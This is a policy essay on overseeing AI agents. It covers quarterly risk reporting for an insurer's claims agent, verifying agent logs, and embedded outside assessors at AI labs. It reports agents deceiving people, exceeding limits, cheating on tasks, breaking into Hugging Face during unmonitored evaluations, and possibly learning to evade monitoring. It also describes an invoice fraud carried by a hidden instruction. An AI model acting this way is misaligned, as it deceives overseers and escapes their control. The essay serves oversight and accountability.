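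METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. However, METR knew of no agents taking extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. A board that saw only a count of rule violations could not tell whether the agents were trying to complete a task or gain power.

METR assessed whole companies at a particular time and hopes to do so again in late 2026. It considers this approach much more promising than the usual one of assessing a single model at its public release. Companies may use a model internally before they release it, and the danger depends partly on their monitoring, which can change while the model stays the same.

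METR acknowledges the report's limits. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. Companies could remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR flagged only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The public report would give a regulator little help in deciding which of the four companies to inspect first.

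Critics also object that METR gave no numerical estimates of risk. "Plausibly" could mean a 5% chance to one reader and a 50% chance to another, and if the next report uses the same word, readers won't be able to tell whether the risk has doubled. In METR's defence, there is no long record of rogue deployments from which to calculate a rate, so any probability would rest on judgement and might look more exact than it was. But METR could have given a wide range with its reasons, as forecasters do for other rare events. Readers could then have checked over several reports how accurate its judgements were.

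METR's warning was useful even without a number. The report came out in May, and in July Hugging Face disclosed the attack that OpenAI's staff had not noticed. That attack showed agents acting together without their developer's knowledge, though it took place during evaluations and wasn't a direct test of METR's conclusion.

A written argument also gives outsiders something specific to challenge. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text.

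The insurer could write a much shorter assessment of its largest possible loss. Suppose its bank blocks any payment above €50,000 and an accountant compares the bank's list with the claims files every morning. The agent makes about 11 irreversible payments a day, so at its normal pace it could lose at most about €550,000 before someone checked. A director could quickly see the weak point, which is that nothing stops a faulty agent from making 200 payments in a day. The insurer could then close this gap with a daily limit on total payments, before losing any money.

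### Choosing between accounts and numbers

The main objection to written accounts is that organisations choose which incidents to describe, and accounts from different organisations are hard to compare. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, shows how misleading a comparison could be. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking companies by these counts would make Anthropic look seven times as bad as OpenAI and every other company look free of incidents, but it is more likely that Anthropic published more detail. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

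Fixed numbers, by contrast, are easy to compare, but managers can manipulate them, as some American states did with their food-assistance error rates. Incident counts are especially easy to manipulate. If the head of claims earns a bonus for reporting fewer than five incidents a quarter, he or she may record the fifth as a "processing anomaly." A regulator should therefore penalise concealment and slow correction, and not set a target for the number of incidents.

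The choice also depends on the decision the board has to make. One good account of the invoice fraud is enough to justify suspending automatic payments, warning other insurers and searching old claims for hidden instructions, even before the board knows how common such fraud is. But it can't show whether the agent is worse than the employees it replaced, who may have fallen for cruder frauds more often. The board needs error rates from comparable samples to judge that, to decide how many reviewers to hire, or to tell whether an update has made the agent less accurate.

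A risk assessment is most useful when an organisation wants to give an agent new powers. If the insurer proposed raising the payment limit to €500,000, last quarter's incidents and error rate would come from an agent that had never been able to pay that much. The worst loss on an ordinary day would rise to about €5.5 million, and the board would have to decide whether one accountant's morning check was still enough.

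## What a complete quarterly report would contain: a worked example

Insurer A, whose reviewers overrode 2% of the agent's decisions and missed most of its mistakes, could report on the agent to its board in a single table. All the figures here are fictitious, including the limits in the last column. A real board would set its limits after measuring how often employees got claims wrong before the company started using the agent. "Ordinary" claims are the 99,000 that involved no irreversible action.

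| Measure | Denominator | This quarter | Uncertainty | Decision it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | None: a total | 100,000 | Full count | Above 120,000: add reviewers first |
| Irreversible actions | All claims; all tool calls | 1,000 (1%; 0.1%) | Full count of what the agent logged | Above 1,200: board reviews the payment limit |
| Payments missing from the agent's log | Payments on the bank's list | 3 of 1,003 | Full count | Any: stop the agent's payments until someone explains the gap |
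| Monitoring coverage | All tool calls | About 97% | Rough: a test system keeps no log | Below 99%: cut unmonitored systems off from payments |
| Wrong proposals by the agent | 400 ordinary claims | 5.0% | 3.3% to 7.6% | Above 7%: withdraw the latest update |
| Wrong final decisions, ordinary claims | The same 400 claims | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% | 17 errors: check 400 more claims; 24 errors: people take over |
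| Wrong final decisions, irreversible actions | 300 of the 1,000 claims | 5.0% | 3.1% to 8.1% | Whole range above 3%: a second person approves each payment |
| Overrides | 100,000 reviewed decisions | 2,000 (2.0%) | Full count | Outside 1.5% to 2.5%: repeat the seeded cases |
| Justified overrides | 200 overrides, checked again | 95%, or about 1,900 | 91% to 97% | Below 50%: retrain reviewers |
| Catch rate | 200 seeded cases | 38% | 32% to 45% | Below 70%: give reviewers more time per claim |
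| Agent errors left after review | None: an estimate from overrides and catch rate | 3,100 | 2,300 to 4,100 | Far from the sampled figure: find the faulty check |
| Successful appeals | Appeals decided; all claims | 40 of 160 (25%); 0.04% | Omits errors nobody contested | Above 30% of appeals: check similar refusals |
| Incidents | None: a written account of each | 1, with 12 wrong payments | Others may be undiscovered | Any: search for similar cases |
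| System changes | None: a dated list | 4, including a new model | Omits changes the provider did not announce | New model: rerun 200 settled claims |

The 3.0% error rate for ordinary claims, which a busy director would probably look at first, is within its limit. But six of the 14 lines require action: the missing payments, the monitoring gap, the errors in irreversible decisions, the catch rate, the fraud and the new model.

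The board should also see how much money the errors involved. Suppose the 12 errors in the 400 ordinary claims came to €4,800, or €12 per claim checked. At that rate, errors over the quarter would total about €1.2 million, but 12 errors are too few for a good estimate. One wrongly refused claim for €20,000 would have made the estimate about five times as large.

### How the measures check one another

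The insurer's two estimates of its wrong decisions roughly agree this quarter. The overrides and seeded cases suggest about 3,200, including 100 that reviewers added, and the random sample suggests about 3,000.

If the override rate falls to 1.2% next quarter, at least three changes could explain the drop. The table uses the true rates, which the insurer can only estimate.

| | Agent errors before review | Catch rate | Wrong final decisions |
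|---|---|---|---|
| This quarter, 2.0% overrides | 5.0% | 38% | 3.2% |
| 1.2%: the agent improved | 3.0% | 38% | 2.0% |
| 1.2%: the reviewers got worse | 5.0% | 22% | 4.0% |
| 1.2%: both happened | 4.2% | 26% | 3.2% |

The last case is the easiest to miss. The agent improves while the reviewers get worse, so sampled errors stay level as overrides fall, and the board may think the insurer is getting the same quality for less effort. With weaker review, a bad update would do more damage. Samples of 400 claims can't reliably tell these cases apart, since they would contain about 13 wrong final decisions at an error rate of 3.2% and 16 at 4.0%. Seeded cases are more reliable, because reviewers would catch about 76 of 200 at this quarter's rate but only 44 if their catch rate fell to 22%.

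Other lines are also easier to interpret together. The three payments missing from the agent's log may have come from the test system that keeps no log, so the insurer should look there first. The 40 successful appeals corrected roughly one in 75 of the wrong decisions, so the board shouldn't treat a low number of appeals in a quarter as strong evidence that few decisions were wrong.

The 12 fraudulent payments can be used to test the sampling. If all 12 were irreversible, a random sample of 300 of the 1,000 irreversible decisions would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. If the reviewers marked every decision in that sample as correct, they were probably relying on the agent's summaries instead of the invoices.

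### From a threshold to a duty to act

Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. But a threshold has no effect unless a particular person has to respond when it is crossed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and monitor the result. It offers a template for recording who does each of these things, how often, at what threshold and with what authority.

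Monitoring found 15 errors in a sample of 300 of the insurer's irreversible decisions. The head of claims then assesses the risk by working out what the errors cost and how much of that money can't be recovered. The decision to act is mostly made in advance, because the board has already set a limit of 3% and the whole estimated range for the error rate is above it. The intervention is to require a second approval for each payment, and the next sample of 300 will show whether it helped.

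People at different levels need different powers. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a radiologist corrects a single AI report, a safety officer looks for patterns across many reports, and a committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. When they applied the template to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread too thinly between two designated overseers. The insurer should therefore name one person for each limit:

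| Signal this quarter | Who must respond | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments missing from the agent's log | Head of payments | Same day | The bank blocks the agent's payments |
| Errors in irreversible decisions | Head of claims | 5 working days | The claims system demands a second approval |
| Catch rate of 38% | Chief operating officer | 10 working days | The agent's daily intake halves |
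| Fraud through a hidden instruction | Head of security | 1 working day | The chair of the risk committee suspends automatic payments |

The automatic consequences in the last column prevent a manager from keeping the agent running unchanged by ignoring an alert. The catch rate goes to the chief operating officer because reviewers with 65 seconds per claim can't fix their own workload. The consequences need some care, since stopping all payments could leave customers in flooded homes. A second approval is the better default where it would control the risk. An outside body may need legal powers to enforce such deadlines, but the board can impose them on its own managers now.

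Limits also need to allow for chance. If the true error rate stayed at 3.2%, a sample of 400 would still contain 17 or more errors in about one quarter in seven. The extra 400 checks would take about 200 hours, which is acceptable for a false alarm. Handing every claim back to people would take far more time, so the limit for doing that is 24 errors, which chance alone would produce in fewer than one quarter in a hundred.

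For some measures, both high and low values are a warning. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends a target band for the share of actions an agent sends to people for approval, because a low share lets consequential actions through without review and a high share exhausts the reviewers. The insurer's band for overrides is similar, but a value outside it should lead to a check and never a penalty.

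Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear responsibilities and missing support, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. Assigning duties this way is sensible but mostly untested.

### Who compiles and verifies the figures

Once a bad figure can lead to restrictions on the agent, managers have a reason to make the figure look better without improving the agent. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

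The insurer is still the obvious organisation to compile the report, because it has the files, understands its policies and can act the same day. A regulator that compiled reports for every insurer would need far more staff, and skilled staff are scarce. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units, and paid much less than private evaluators did.

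Raw logs would let the overseer check for anything the author of a summary chose to leave out. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain personal data and the agent's intermediate reasoning, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. If the insurer sent the regulator a full copy every quarter, attackers would have two such targets.

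Raw logs can also be wrong. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness, the software that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls. The researchers then added a hash chain, which reveals later edits to a record, to one harness and made that harness omit or invent model output in 28 runs. The hash chain passed as valid in all 28, because nobody had edited the false records after the harness wrote them.

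When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, a human panel reading carefully identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean ones. Comparing records with a separate ledger of the traffic between harness and model worked much better, detecting 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the same success rate may not hold for insurance claims. But the insurer can already check its record of payments against the bank's list.

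*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that a second record is necessary. If an agent takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of its log, the log is identical to one from an agent that never took the action, so nobody can confirm from that log alone that the agent obeyed the rule. The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the control of the agent and the team running it.

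Zhao therefore recommends specifying four things before a check begins: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. A single claim without a review in a complete record would disprove the insurer's statement that people reviewed all 100,000 claims, but confirming the statement requires evidence for every claim. If the insurer has lost a day's records, the auditor should report the answer as unknown and name the missing records. Zhao illustrates the method with constructed records and has not tested it on a working agent.

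Ideally, the insurer compiles the report and the overseer controls the steps where the insurer could gain by cheating. The overseer should get the list of payments directly from the bank, draw the samples itself after the quarter has closed, and recheck some files that the insurer marked as correct. Suppose the insurer's reviewers had hidden 12 more errors among the 388 ordinary claims they marked as correct. An assessor who rechecked 100 of those claims at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one hidden error.

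The overseer would then need to read raw logs only for the claims it checks and for incidents, preferably on the insurer's premises. The provider has to make this access possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes agent developers responsible for building logs that capture inputs, tool calls and reasoning, and deployers responsible for protecting those logs.

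The insurer can also delete personal data without losing the audit trail. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that encrypts the sensitive contents and stores them separately from the record of each decision and its outcome. When the retention period ends, the system destroys the contents, but an auditor can still verify that each decision took place. Someone with full control of the system could rewrite the whole log, so an outside party should hold a copy of its latest digital fingerprint.

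### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Customers have a strong claim to know how often an agent gets decisions like theirs wrong, and publication lets researchers compare insurers. The arguments against it are commercial secrecy, security, privacy and the fear of embarrassment. The disclosure table that Charnock and colleagues propose for AI developers has four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Adapted to the insurer, with their split between public summaries and confidential detail, it might look like this:

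| Category | Public version | Confidential version |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the agent may decide; error rates with their ranges | Error rates by claim type; the files behind them |
| Usage | Claims, irreversible actions, overrides and appeals | Every tool and permission, with its limits |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring coverage; catch rate after a delay | Seeded cases, fraud alerts and exact monitoring gaps |
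| Governance | Which role answers for each limit; incidents and corrections | Reviewers' results by team; weaknesses not yet fixed |

An AI developer has a stronger commercial argument for secrecy than the insurer does. Charnock and colleagues worry that figures on computing power could reveal a developer's research strategy and push its rivals to go faster. A rival insurer could learn almost nothing about how to build a better agent from a 3.0% error rate. Publishing the rate might embarrass the insurer, but that is a poor reason to withhold it.

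Security is a better reason. A fraudster who learned that extra checks start at €10,000 would ask for €9,900. The 38% catch rate is a harder case because it matters both to customers and to anyone planning a fraud. The insurer could send it to the regulator immediately and publish it a quarter later, after having time to improve it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay for some details of developers' models.

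Privacy limits how finely the insurer can divide its public figures. A count of one refused claim for a rare illness in a small town could identify the customer. The insurer should merge such small groups in the public version and give the regulator the full breakdown.

Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure to publish might discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. A confidential version reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, because the company may also fear the regulator's reaction.

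US insurance regulators have been testing a similar form of confidential reporting. Their association, the NAIC, piloted its AI Systems Evaluation Tool in 12 states, with four sets of questions on how much insurers use AI, how they govern it, their high-risk systems and their data, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. States planned to use their authority to examine insurers to keep the answers confidential, according to Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. The NAIC scheduled the pilot for March to September, with possible adoption in November (NAIC, 2026). By August the tool had become a "risk evaluation supplement," and Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* says it is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

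### How often to report

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the EU AI Act relies largely on reports made before a system goes on the market. Such a report may be accurate when it is written but miss what an agent does later, on new tasks and in new settings. They warn that periodic updates may not solve the problem either, and recommend giving regulators a continuous view of how agents behave.

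The insurer's agent decides about 1,100 claims a day. If a faulty update on the first day of a quarter raised its error rate by 2 percentage points, the insurer would make about 22 extra mistakes a day, or about 2,000 by the end of the quarter. The regulator would hear of them only after the insurer had compiled its report.

Charnock and colleagues consider reporting on a fixed schedule easier to enforce and verify than reporting after significant changes, which relies on companies to notice and admit that something has changed. Reports triggered by frequent changes might also be rushed. They recommend combining the two, with a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They also cite a proposal to scale a report's depth to the increase in risk, so a quarter with little added risk could need only a short update.

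A live feed of everything would be a poor substitute for the quarterly report, because a regulator watching it daily would mostly see look-ups and random variation. NIST (2026) still lists how often to monitor as an open question.

The insurer should therefore decide how often to check each measure. It can compare its payments with the bank's list every day, check 30 claims every week and estimate error rates every quarter. The regulator should get a notice within days when a figure crosses a serious limit. It should also have standing access to daily totals without customers' data. This would give the regulator much of the visibility that Gardhouse and colleagues want, without making it read a million tool calls a quarter.

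### Why the report needs a log of changes

A quarterly average can combine the results of two different agents. Suppose the insurer's provider installed a new model halfway through the quarter, and the error rate rose from 2% to 4%. The average would still be 3.0%. A sample of 200 claims from each half would contain about four errors before the change and eight after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a dated log of changes, the insurer would know to take larger samples from before and after the new model was installed.

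The insurer may not know the model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the model a company is serving. They scored nine model providers on 29 questions, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary access to the models. They also assessed seven hosting companies on a shorter list. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence.

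Seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one evaluated. Anthropic alone named a fixed version it had tested, but Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 used the models' general names and didn't specify which dated version had produced the results. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

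Abraham and Bucknall measured public disclosure, so their results don't show how often providers change models secretly. A large customer may also get better information through its contract. Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, identifies each version by a digital fingerprint, so a customer can check later that it is using the same version.

The model is only one part of an agent, and Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different kinds of change. A large shift in what a system can do would require a full new evaluation, and a measurable drift in its behaviour would require updated documents. The provider would log changes to the system's instructions, filters, tools or retrieved data, and would have to disclose the log within a set time. Their numerical thresholds are illustrative, and they warn that providers might learn to do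 well on the chosen tests while behaviour drifts in ways those tests don't measure.

The insurer's log should cover its own changes as well as the provider's, because changing one sentence about water damage in the agent's instructions may affect more customers than a new model does. This quarter the log would list the new model, two edits to the agent's instructions, and permission to use another customer database. Each entry should give the date, the old and new versions, the person who approved the change, the result of any test, and the claims decided before and after the change.

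The insurer could detect unannounced changes by rerunning the same 200 settled claims every week, with payments disconnected. An agent may answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the insurer must first measure the normal variation. If about four answers usually change each week and then 20 do, it should ask the provider what happened. Its contract with the provider should permit these tests, because six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

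## The case for company boards and invited outside assessors

The insurer's board can set limits for its AI agent this week without anyone's permission, and it could invite an outside assessor to inspect the agent next month. Oversight by agreement can therefore start long before a law takes effect. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing access to the company's internal systems. On 5 November METR published an assessment of Anthropic that drew on extensive non-public data.

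Companies may also show an invited assessor things they would never publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company under agreed terms of access. Letting an assessor read secret training records in the company's offices is safer than sending the records elsewhere. An assessor on site can also ask an engineer about an odd result and follow it up at once. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk that assessors carry secrets to a rival. A company can reduce that risk by vetting assessors and making them wait before they work for a competitor.

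Outside tests of a finished model can't replace this. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR met a similar limit when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its estimate of how long a task the model could complete half the time was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also worried that later models might appear to behave better only because they had learned to evade monitoring, and concluded that nobody could rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

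Few people can do these assessments, and the EU's AI Office pays much less than private evaluators do. Companies can invite the same experts in without a public body having to recruit them. One METR researcher found new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in three weeks, and METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack.

Companies can also revise an agreement much faster than a parliament can revise a law. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and made the contract terms themselves confidential. A year later, though no law required it, OpenAI agreed that assessors could publish their own conclusions and describe the restrictions they had worked under.

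### What gives an internal body authority

A committee that can only advise will have influence for as long as managers agree with it. To overrule them, it needs several powers that support one another:

| Power | What it would mean at the insurer |
|---|---|
| To halt a deployment | The risk committee can stop the agent's payments without asking the chief executive |
| To reach staff and logs directly | It can draw its own sample of claims and talk to reviewers without their manager |
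| To spend its own budget | It can pay for 250 hours of checking a quarter, even if the head of claims wants to cut it |
| To stay in office | The chief executive can't remove members who object |
| To demand an answer | Managers must accept or reject each recommendation in writing by a deadline |

The committee's power to stop the agent is of little use unless it can also get figures that the head of claims hasn't selected, because otherwise it will probably never learn that it should stop anything. It also needs milder powers, such as ordering a second approval for large payments, because it will often do nothing if its only option is a complete halt.

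A duty to answer an assessor's findings is the least burdensome option, and a company could adopt it immediately. Charnock and colleagues propose that AI developers make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings. The developer would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and its plan for doing so, and report its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Management could still reject a recommendation, but it could not quietly ignore one, and a later investigation would have a record of management's reasons.

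Formal powers can also fail when a board uses them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove him but not enough support inside the company to make the decision last. A committee has a better chance of making its decisions last if it explains its concerns to staff and investors early and uses small interventions before large ones.

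### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's Trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the terms gave this committee the power to require safety measures rather than only recommend them. It can even halt a model's release when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

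But the committee's explicit power to halt applies to releases, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in internal evaluations. Its power to require safety measures may extend to internal work, but the committee would have to know about a dangerous evaluation in time. For a company that runs its most capable agents on its own research, the power to suspend internal use matters at least as much as the power to delay a product.

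According to Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The Trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow amendments to it.

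Anthropic's trustees have less financial reason than ordinary shareholders to favour a profitable but risky model. But their power is slower to use, because if they thought Anthropic should stop using an agent, they would have to persuade the directors or elect new ones while the agent kept working. The Trust is better placed to change the company's general attitude to risk than to deal with an incident outside working hours, which requires someone on call with authority to switch off the agent.

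### The White House Accord

Agreements can also cover several competitors at once. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates in early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force:

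| What each company has promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance | January 2027 |

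The pledges remain voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment but not a fine. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on New Year's Eve, before the audit had started. The board review is looser still, since a company only has to "aim" to hold the meeting.

Even so, dates make the promises easier to check. In January, journalists can ask all six companies to name their auditors, and a refusal would be informative. A common timetable also weakens the excuse that a careful company will fall behind its rivals. But what an auditor can find depends on its contract, so two companies could both report full compliance even if one gave its auditor access to the whole building and the other provided only a meeting room and a slide deck.

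### The terms for embedded assessors

METR's staff have broader access at Anthropic than any of the four assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people from METR have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

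| Agreement | What the assessor examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like, including internal tools | Its own conclusions; Anthropic may redact but not veto |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, after possible redactions |
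| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after possible redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Results on released models only |
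| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Lessons as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The length of the work varies as much as its scope. Amodei promised a continuing arrangement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, with a broader assessment planned for early 2027. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second project, to test OpenAI's monitors. A short visit can answer a narrow question, but it can't show whether a company keeps its promises after the assessors leave. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

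METR chooses its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has selected. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds if OpenAI doesn't use them to exclude critics.

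All of these companies and assessors expect some secrets to stay out of public reports, so the important questions are who decides what to remove and whether readers will know. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another restriction, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's mistaken remark, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of a true one, although Apollo may then report the refusal.

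Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a large gap, because the worst incidents of 2026 involved internal use. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The arrangement could work well if the committee uses its powers, because Transluce would give it knowledge that it lacks and that Transluce has no authority to act on.

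OpenAI can ask its assessors to postpone publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's principles for assessors, which include time to fix findings first. Delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use. It would be much less reasonable for a finding that a safety test is badly designed, because the public gains nothing from waiting. Any delay should also have a fixed end, since a company that could renew it indefinitely could in practice block publication.

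If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redaction, it first raises the matter with its contact there, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee, which is valuable because the executives may be the people who refused access.

METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI. If assessors couldn't describe such limits, readers couldn't tell whether they had found nothing or hadn't been allowed to look.

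METR has already used this right. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they can see how much from a table METR added of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

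METR also used its freedom to disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A company that only wanted a favourable reference would not have been pleased to publish alongside that finding.

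### Whether any assessor can require a change

As the companies and assessors describe them, none of these agreements lets an assessor order the company to change anything. An assessor can recommend, publish, complain to a committee or leave. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

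Gyges (2026) is much harsher in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude METR on those grounds. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks have no power to remove their supervisors.

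Under Anthropic's published standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. The standard doesn't cover social ties, which are hard to avoid in a field this small because the people who understand frontier models often used to work with the people who build them. These ties are a good reason to rotate assessors and use more than one organisation, but they don't show that METR's findings are wrong. METR's disagreement over the threshold is some evidence of its independence.

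Publicity gives some power to an assessor that has no right to give orders. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings about Anthropic raised concern in the field, and that some people are calling for new regulation. But this pressure works best when findings are dramatic, and a newspaper is unlikely to run a story about a claims agent whose reviewers catch 38% of its mistakes.

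A company could give its assessor more power by contract. For example, the insurer's contract with its assessor could extend the board's automatic consequences for missed deadlines to managers who fail to answer the assessor. The insurer could also promise to give six months' notice and explain its reasons publicly before ending the contract. It could still break these promises, but only openly and with some consequences for itself. AI developers could accept similar terms for internal agents, and if they were reluctant, it would be worth asking why.

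### What invited reviews can miss

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block METR from sharing conclusions that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone after the check. METR nevertheless warned that the evaluation was not "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on. It still considered the evaluation an excellent step forward, because the two organisations could try out methods without the friction of a formal relationship.

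The June evaluation also shows how an invited assessor can be reassured too easily. METR counted OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" as a positive sign because it had uncovered bad behaviour. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during evaluations that the monitors didn't cover. METR had seen incidents that OpenAI detected and shared, but it could not learn from them what OpenAI had missed. An assessor with a full list of training and evaluation systems could have compared it with the list of monitored ones.

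Being on site does not guarantee such access. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### The criticism of OpenAI's terms

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." Critics consider the November agreements a retreat. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report that a manager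 ignored a fault may well keep quiet.

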